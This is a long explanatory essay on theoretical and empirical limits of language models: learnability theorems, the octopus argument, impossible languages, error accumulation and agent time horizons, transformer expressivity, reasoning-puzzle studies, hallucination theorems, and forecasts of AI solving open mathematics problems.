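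Adding probabilities changes this. Suppose speakers of a finite "ha" language use all its sentences equally often, while speakers of the infinite one use "ha" half the time, "ha ha" a quarter of the time, and so on. A learner who knows this can count how often each sentence occurs and will, with probability 1, eventually settle on the right language. The theorem therefore depends on letting the presenter choose the order of sentences without regard to how people talk.

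Gold's result also depends on a peculiar standard of success. His learner must get the language exactly right in every possible environment but may take any finite amount of time. A child needs only to get close enough, in a normal environment, within a few years. Johnson cites an estimate that this takes about 4.3 million sentences. With any fixed deadline, Gold's learner could not reliably tell apart even two overlapping languages, because the presenter could use only sentences they share until the deadline had passed. Gold's task is harder than a child's in some ways and easier in others, so success at one does not imply success at the other.

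Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, which causes no trouble for people who use calculators. Gold's theorem is a worst-case result of this kind. It gives little support to the idea that grammar is innate, and no evidence against it. Children still need some inductive bias, and the theorem does not establish whether that bias is innate or specific to language.

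### Generating sentences without identifying the language

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's hostile presenter and his lack of probabilities but changed the task. Their learner only has to reach a point after which every sentence it produces is new and valid, without ever having to name the language. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for any list of infinite languages that can be numbered first, second, third and so on, including lists for which naming the language is impossible.

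In the simplest example, the sentences are whole numbers. Each language is an endless sequence with a constant step, running either upwards or in both directions. Suppose the learner has seen 10 and 16. The step could be 6, 3, 2 or 1, and the learner may never find out whether the sequence has a lowest number. But every sequence that contains 10 and 16 also contains 22, 28, 34 and so on, so the learner can keep producing correct new numbers forever.

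In harder cases, the remaining candidates may have no unseen sentence in common. The learner works through the numbered list, discards every language that conflicts with the examples, and marks a surviving language only if it lies inside all the earlier survivors. Each marked language therefore lies inside those marked before it. Any earlier language that doesn't contain the whole true language will eventually conflict with an example, after which the true language stays marked permanently. At each step, the learner looks a little further down the list and generates from the last language it has marked. Once it has looked far enough, that language is either the true one or lies inside it, so the output is valid even though the learner never identifies which marked language is true.

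To avoid invalid sentences, the learner may end up producing sentences from an ever smaller part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a trade-off between validity and breadth is unavoidable. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) showed that it is for a large family of models, including those that predict the next token. For most collections of languages, such a model cannot both avoid invalid sentences and cover the whole language.

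Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem is no more realistic than Gold's. It sets no limit on how many examples the learner needs, and it does not explain why neural networks write well. But it shows that Gold's theorem never ruled out a machine that learns to write English from English text, which doesn't require identifying the grammar. Here too, working examples came before the theory, since language models were already writing fluently when Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem appeared, 57 years after Gold's.

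### The octopus

Writing valid sentences is different from understanding them. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define form as the observable marks or sounds, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to convey with it, which concerns something outside language. A text contains only the expressions, and they argue that more text cannot supply what the speakers wanted to convey.

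Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and pretends to be B. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it still passes as B by answering "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said to similar messages. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, because it can't connect the words to sticks and bears.

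In another example, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program. Bender and Koller argue that code alone does not contain the information needed. They concede that real code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner could perhaps work out the meaning of Java from those. But they say a human developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests. Ordinary text contains similar material, such as worked sums, and instructions with descriptions of what happened when somebody followed them. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can learn from this material without being specially equipped to do so.

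### What happened to the examples

Bender and Koller tried their examples on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They asked it for advice on fighting a bear with sticks and printed the first five answers. One recommended punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. Another suggested placing the sticks over one's head to stop feeling fear. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the arithmetic problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

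The prediction about arithmetic was already wrong when the paper was presented in July 2020. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a much larger model trained only to predict text. After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-3 solved virtually all the two-digit additions in a test, but only about 9% of the five-digit ones. It had not mastered addition in general, but it could easily add three and five.

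Progress on everyday situations like the bear attack was less clear-cut. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reran 80 common-sense problems from 2020 on a newer version of the model. The newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers and mostly kept to the subject, but still made subtler mistakes. OpenAI had also trained it on examples of good answers to people's requests, so it wasn't a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense. Today's leading models aren't either, and many of them also learn from images. Their successes therefore cannot refute a claim about text alone, but they make that claim less important for predicting what AI systems will do.

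Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, uses inductive bias to explain why the prediction failed. Early astronomers couldn't visit the planets, but they found good theories of planetary motion, partly by preferring simple explanations. An octopus could similarly consider many possible worlds above the sea and settle on the simplest one that accounts for the messages. Guerzhoy concludes that any barriers to learning about the world this way are "not well-understood".

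That last step is an argument from ignorance, and a fairly weak one if nobody knows how to find such barriers. The result on arithmetic is stronger evidence, but arithmetic is a favourable case, because written sums show almost everything that matters about how numbers relate. Astronomers also knew which lights in the sky their theories were about, whereas the octopus might work out that coconuts are hard, grow on trees and can be thrown, and still be unable to pick one out from a row of objects.

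### Behaviour and meaning

Bender and Koller make two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The one about behaviour is that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They don't say how sensitive the test must be, so a defender of the claim can respond to any success by asking for a harder test. Their arithmetic example is more useful because it specifies a task, and it counts against their view of what text can teach.

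Bender and Koller also claim that a system trained only on text would not have learned meaning, however well it performed. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, calls their scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". Even if the octopus gave good advice on fending off a bear, this would not prove that it understood, since they allow that a listener can find meaning in replies from a speaker that meant nothing by them. Similarly, they say that if a model trained only on separate texts in two languages translated as well as one trained on paired texts, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but one could instead infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

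The view that meaning can't be learned from text alone is consistent with anything a language model might do, so it doesn't predict which tasks models will fail. A person who wants to know whether a model can translate a contract or find a bug needs evidence about its behaviour. The view matters more for other questions, such as whether a model's statements refer to anything. Even there, the lack of a direct link to the world in the training data doesn't settle the question by itself, because the right inductive bias may make up for what the data leave open.

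### Languages no child could learn

Chomsky and others have argued that we can learn nothing about human language from language models because the models can learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones. Ziv, Lan and Chemla set out the reasoning in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025). On this view, children are born with strong biases about grammar, so human languages are a small part of all conceivable languages. Their rules depend on how words group into phrases, never on counting words. A learner without that bias should find both kinds of rule equally easy to learn.

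Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn impossible languages as easily as English in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule for each sentence length. Others reversed all or part of the sentence, or put a marker for the verb's number and tense four words after the verb instead of directly after it. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. English was the easiest to learn and random shuffling the hardest. The gap with English was much smaller for reversal, and smallest for the counting rules, which are closest to the impossible languages the Chomskyans had in mind.

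The random shuffle is a poor test because nobody could predict it. Ten different words can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so any learner faces about 22 bits of uncertainty per sentence. This supports the argument in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the languages models find difficult are simply more complex or random. A fixed shuffle is more informative because anyone who knows the rule can undo it. The sentence holds as much information as before, so any extra difficulty must come from how the model learns. Kallini and colleagues think the difficulty comes from a bias towards information locality, meaning that words that help predict each other tend to be close together. The bias is real and natural languages suit it, but it is much more general than an innate grammar.

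Later experiments gave conflicting results on how strong the preference is. Ziv and colleagues trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on altered versions of each. In most cases the model learned the altered version about as easily as the original, and sometimes more easily. Their results may differ from those of Kallini and colleagues because Kallini's team shuffled tokens, which can break words into pieces, while Ziv's team moved whole words. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), by contrast, GPT-2's final loss was 2.2 times as high on reversed English as on normal English, although the experimenters had expected no difference. Reversing a sentence doesn't change its information content, so such a large gap must come from the model or the training setup.

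Model size seems to matter too. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with models from two newer families. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered language than on its unaltered counterpart.

| Change to English | GPT-2 (114 million weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
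| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Part of sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

For every change except the random shuffle, the largest model had the smallest gap, which favours the critics. But Jia and colleagues gave the larger models further training (fine-tuning) after those models had already learned from huge amounts of ordinary text. Someone who knows English well can pick up a code based on English even if they could not have learned that code as a first language. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which languages a large model would learn most easily from scratch.

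Nobody has yet run the comparison that would matter most to Chomskyans, between a counting rule and a rule that requires finding the end of a phrase. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), which defends this kind of research, cites the linguist Tim Hunter's objection that Kallini and colleagues did not compare impossible languages with ones based on phrase structure. Their ordinary rule puts the marker straight after the verb. A learner could follow it by counting zero words past the verb, so it isn't a fair contrast with a counting rule.

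The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who worked with Kallini on the 2024 experiments, defend language models as evidence about learning because the models learn complex sentence structure without strong built-in knowledge of grammar. Critics reply that children learn from far less language. If a sentence averages ten words, the 4.3 million sentences in Johnson's estimate come to about 43 million words, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, several thousand times as many. Language models show that a learner can acquire grammar from text without an innate grammar, but children might still need one to learn from so few words.

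## Theoretical limits on what language models can compute and get right

Gold's theorem and the octopus argument concern what a system could learn from text. Critics have also argued that the way a trained language model produces answers limits what it can ever do. They say its errors multiply with every token it writes, its fixed number of layers prevents long computations, and it will always make some false statements. The mathematics behind these arguments is mostly sound, but people disagree about whether its assumptions hold for the systems in use.

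### Errors that multiply

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In lectures in 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this dooms such models. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that no later token can bring it back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

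(1 − e)ⁿ.

An answer of 1,000 tokens is only about 750 words long. If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, the chance that the whole answer is correct is about 0.004%. At 0.1% per token, it is about 37%. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of error, whatever came before, and that the model never corrects an error. If a model with an e of 1% corrects nine errors out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of success over 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%.

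Voting can do even better. Suppose each step has two possible answers, and a system generates the step repeatedly until one answer is two votes ahead. If each vote is independently wrong 1% of the time, the wrong answer wins about once in 9,800 steps, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds 90% of the time. Requiring a lead of three votes raises this to 99.9%. Voting corrects only random errors, though, so it doesn't help with a step that the model gets wrong every time.

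So the formula sets no limit until somebody measures how often errors go uncorrected. The best-known data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes half the time. The paper also reported that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat actions that had failed.

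In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that LeCun's formula roughly fitted METR's data if each step was a minute of human work. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR had measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which was within the margin of error. Ord suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

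In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where t is the length of the task and λ sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply.

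| Length of task, relative to the 50% horizon | Success at a constant rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

LeCun's formula therefore underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies about 37 seconds. Ord calls horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain", because another curve that fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's gives horizons 20 times as long.

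Even this revision may have gone too far. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 40% chance for each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, it completes 65% of one-hour tasks and 48.5% of two-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would give 42% for the two-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall over time, although it is constant within every task.

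Tasks seem to differ in this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would give six identical results in six runs. Many of an agent's failures must therefore come from things it cannot do, and fewer from the accumulated chance errors that LeCun's formula describes.

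Other experiments are less encouraging for agents. Zhao gave two reasoning models an artificial task and a version twice as long, then compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version. The longer lists in its prompt seemed to be the largest single cause for both models, though they explained only about half of the drop in one of them. Errors on the same steps were therefore more frequent in the longer task, which made it harder than the formula implies. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that a curve like LeCun's fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply.

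LeCun's conclusion has held up less well than the formula, because developers have greatly reduced the error rate while still using models that write one token at a time. METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about one hour for the best model a year earlier. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Under Ord's original assumption, an increase from one hour to 27 hours means the chance of failure per minute of human work fell from about 1.2% to 0.04%.

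The exact time horizons are uncertain. METR's suite in March 2026 had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that treating the human completion times as uncertain changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Human completion time also tracks difficulty for AI unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, although with a constant failure rate per minute AI would be much more likely to fail the longer ones.

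Everyday work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a reason to doubt that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can do three days of an employee's work, but it doesn't support the earlier claim that errors must accumulate at a fixed rate.

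### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through the same stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token take in information from other tokens, and further calculations then transform the result. GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses all of them to choose each token, so if it has to answer at once, it cannot spend longer on whether a 300-digit number is prime than on what two plus two equals.

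Complexity theorists describe this limit with circuits, which are fixed networks of simple logical units called gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates in the longest chain between input and output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate in these circuits can test whether at least a given number of its inputs are on, much like the output unit of a perceptron.

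A transformer that answers in one pass falls in this class because each layer only adds, multiplies and divides numbers and applies a few similar functions. If each number has a limited number of digits, a circuit of constant depth can compute a layer, including the sums over long lists, so a fixed number of layers also needs only constant depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

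TC⁰ is more powerful than it may sound, since it contains parity, which perceptrons with restricted units cannot compute. One layer of gates can test whether at least one input is on, at least two, at least three and so on. Adding the results with alternating signs gives 1 if an odd number of inputs are on and 0 otherwise.

Tracking the order of five cups through repeated rearrangements is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. The obvious method works out the new order after every move, so the number of steps grows with the number of moves. A quicker method combines neighbouring moves in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This needs only about ten rounds for 1,000 moves, but the number of rounds still grows, slowly, with the number of moves.

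Nobody has proved that constant depth is too little to track the cups. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) says only that the cup problem, in its mathematical form, is "widely conjectured" to lie outside TC⁰. Theorists have not even proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The claim that a one-pass transformer cannot track the cups therefore depends on both a theorem about transformers and a conjecture about circuits.

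The conjecture is still reasonable. Proofs that circuits cannot do something are hard to find, so the lack of one here is only weak evidence against the conjecture. Theorists have also looked for shallow circuits for such problems for decades without success, and a circuit, if one existed, would probably be easier to find than an impossibility proof.

Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns inputs of unlimited length. If each round of pairing took a few layers, a network with several dozen layers could in principle track the cups through 1,000 moves. We can't tell from the theorem at what length a particular model will start to fail.

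### How written steps add computing power

A model can avoid the limit by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. With the cups, it can write down the current order after each move. To write the next line, it needs only the latest order and one new move, which a shallow network can easily combine. Each written token goes back in as input, and the model runs its layers again to produce the next one, so it can make more passes through its fixed number of layers by writing more tokens.

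*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much this adds. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, transformers can solve only problems in a class called L, which is relatively close to TC⁰. If the number grows in proportion to the length, they can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cups. With enough further steps they can solve every problem in P, and with no limit on steps they can simulate any computer program. In the proofs, the transformer typically writes out a simple computer's operations one at a time.

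These results show that suitable weights exist. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, the results don't show that a transformer can *learn* to use written steps well. Developers have since trained models to do so with reinforcement learning, rewarding chains of thought that lead to correct answers, and these models have helped solve famous open problems in mathematics.

Measurements suggest that the written steps matter a great deal. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. Under that restriction, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's horizons for agents that can reason in writing are hundreds of times longer and grow faster, although the tasks are different. People who cited the limits of TC⁰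 were right that a single pass is a severe restriction, but developers can avoid it by letting models write out their reasoning.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), which many readers took as evidence of a deeper limit. The researchers tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

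The models had to list every move in a puzzle's solution. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and neither kind solved any of the hardest ones. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but never with ten. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. Giving the models a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Near the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, they wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more.

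A fall from near-perfect scores to zero needn't mean that a model has lost the ability to reason. By LeCun's formula, a solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right finishes five disks 97% of the time and ten disks 36% of the time. If it gets 99% right, the figures are 73% and 0.003%. A small error rate can cause a collapse because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, but it doesn't explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles.

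Alex Lawsen replied within days in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which the model Claude Opus wrote. The reply made three main points. Some solutions were too long for the models' output limits, and the models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list of moves short. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three people cannot carry six or more pairs across under the rules, yet the experimenters counted these as failures. Models also did well on 15 disks when asked for a program to print the moves instead of the moves themselves.

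Some of the puzzles had no solution, so failing them isn't evidence of weak reasoning, but the models also failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved. Output limits explain only part of the results. If a move takes about ten tokens, a full solution for ten disks needs about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. Thirteen disks would need about 82,000. The programs the models wrote on request show that they knew the method, but the method for a famous puzzle is easy to recall, and carrying it out without error is a different skill.

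In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later repeated two of the puzzles, and the results supported each side on one. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages. But they solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable ones.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. They gave it the method, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The result shows that a system built from language models can carry out a million dependent steps, as expected from the arithmetic of voting when errors are mostly random. It doesn't prove deep reasoning, because the model didn't have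 to plan.

### Proofs that false statements are unavoidable

"Hallucination" usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact. Several theorems seem to show that language models will always hallucinate, but they define the word in different ways.

Ziwei Xu and colleagues gave the broadest result in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They count any disagreement between a model and a computable "ground truth" as a hallucination, according to Karpowicz's summary in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025). Suppose someone numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as one that model 1 doesn't give, the correct answer to question 2 as one that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on. Model 7 is then wrong about question 7 and every later question, and every other model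 is likewise wrong from the question with its own number onward.

The proof is valid, but it defines the "correct" answers solely to contradict the models. It also applies to any other computer program that answers questions. A model that replies "I don't know" still counts as hallucinating, because that reply isn't the correct answer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model must ever make a false statement about chemistry or history.

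A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving each time. A model that fails on question 20 and all later questions is wrong about once in 524,000 questions. Suzuki and colleagues develop this idea in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), and prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes.

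In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a theorem that is more relevant to practice. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch, which nobody can work out from other facts, and it assumes that the model is calibrated. This means roughly that the model's probabilities match how often things are true, so about a tenth of the statements to which it gives a probability of 10% should be true.

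Suppose the training data contain 10,000 such statements, and 2,000 of them appear exactly once. By a standard statistical estimate from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next true statement will be new is about 2,000 in 10,000, or 20%. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. When the model generates statements of this kind, it will hallucinate about 20% of the time.

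The full theorem includes error terms that can make it uninformative. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version, with weaker assumptions, becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough compared with the number of possible unseen statements. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times, such as the capital of France, or about questions with a systematic answer, such as sums.

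Kalai and Vempala warn that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". The result applies to calibrated models, and developers can give up calibration. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues explain why a model trained only to predict text tends to be calibrated. If making all its confident predictions slightly more or less confident would lower its loss, training can easily make that change. Further training has other goals, and GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards.

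A program that didn't need to be useful could easily avoid hallucination altogether by answering questions from a fixed database, doing sums with a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination partly on benchmarks that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the model's average score only when it was more than 75% sure.

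Looking things up helps in a different way, because the model no longer has to recall a rare fact. It can still misread a source, and the source can be wrong. Karpowicz distinguishes whether an answer is true from whether the evidence supports it. A computer can sometimes check support from the answer and the evidence alone, but nothing inside the model can guarantee truth in every case.

Karpowicz also proves a conditional impossibility theorem. It treats a model's parts as sources that each hold some knowledge and compete to influence the answer. When they all compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can meet four standards at once: truthfully report the knowledge they hold, add no unjustified confidence, keep every relevant part involved, and give the best possible answer. By these standards, a guess that turns out to be true can count as a hallucination. Karpowicz says the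 result is not "a proof that every model or every query must fail".

The theorems don't predict whether error rates will fall over time, and in OpenAI's tests during 2025 they moved in both directions. In April, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions in PersonQA, a test about public figures, against 16% for the older o1. It also got more answers right, because it attempted more of them. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI later compared two small reasoning models:

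| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (August 2025) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answered no more questions correctly, but it made about a third as many errors because it declined to answer over half the questions. Web search seems to reduce errors too. OpenAI found that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error when GPT-5 reasoned before answering. Both models could search, so some of the improvement must have come from better use of the search results.

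## Whether AI could solve famous open problems in mathematics

A model that often makes false statements can still do good mathematics if something checks its work, because a wrong proof does little harm once the checker rejects it. In 2025 nobody knew whether such a system could solve a problem that had been open for decades. Hundreds of people recorded how likely they thought it was, many giving reasons, and the question was settled about a year later.

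### The forecasts

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, people selected for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The table gives the experts' answers, from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), next to those of one superforecaster, Dan Mayland.

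| By | Lowest quarter of experts (at most) | Median expert | Highest quarter of experts (at least) | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 80% |

The superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public had median forecasts similar to the experts'. Individual experts differed much more than the groups did. For 2040, a tenth of them gave a probability of 95% or more, and another tenth gave 10% or less.

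Forecasters on the website Metaculus considered a stricter question, in which an AI system had to work independently and its proof had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast from the 17 people who had answered *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035.

### The reasons

Many of the panel's doubters thought current AI used the wrong method. They wrote that AI would need "entirely new architectures", or that matching patterns could not produce the necessary creativity. One specialist wrote that current AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that "would be very easy for top working mathematicians".

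That was a fair description of the AI of 2025. By late May that year, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

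Another panelist doubted that the usual training could take a model past human experts, because reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers can be scored. Optimists replied that mathematics is unusually easy to check. They expected better language models to be enough, especially with specialised tools and human partners.

Doubters also used base rates, meaning how often people had solved such problems before. People had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in the 25 years since the prize began, and some had been open for over a century. Optimists mostly ignored this or said that AI would change the rate.

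Optimists and doubters interpreted the same test results differently. Optimists pointed to gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Doubters replied that Olympiad problems are meant for gifted school students to solve in an afternoon, and that AI still solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

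The remaining disagreement was about whom to trust. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Optimists often cited this as concrete evidence, while doubters generally dismissed it or didn't mention it. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the problems.

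### How Mayland reached 80%

Mayland, also a co-author of the panel's research, explained his reasoning in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He began with the word "solved", which meant that the Clay Institute had recognised the solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, so he gave 2027 a 2% probability.

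He then looked for a base rate. He rejected one solution per 25 years, the rate since the prize began, because most of the problems are much older than the prize. He put their average age at about 100 years, which gives one solution in 700 problem-years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve one of the other six is 4% within five years and 12% within fifteen. The rate he rejected gives 18% and 45%. The choice of starting date therefore changes the answer by a factor of about four, and neither calculation includes any speed-up from AI.

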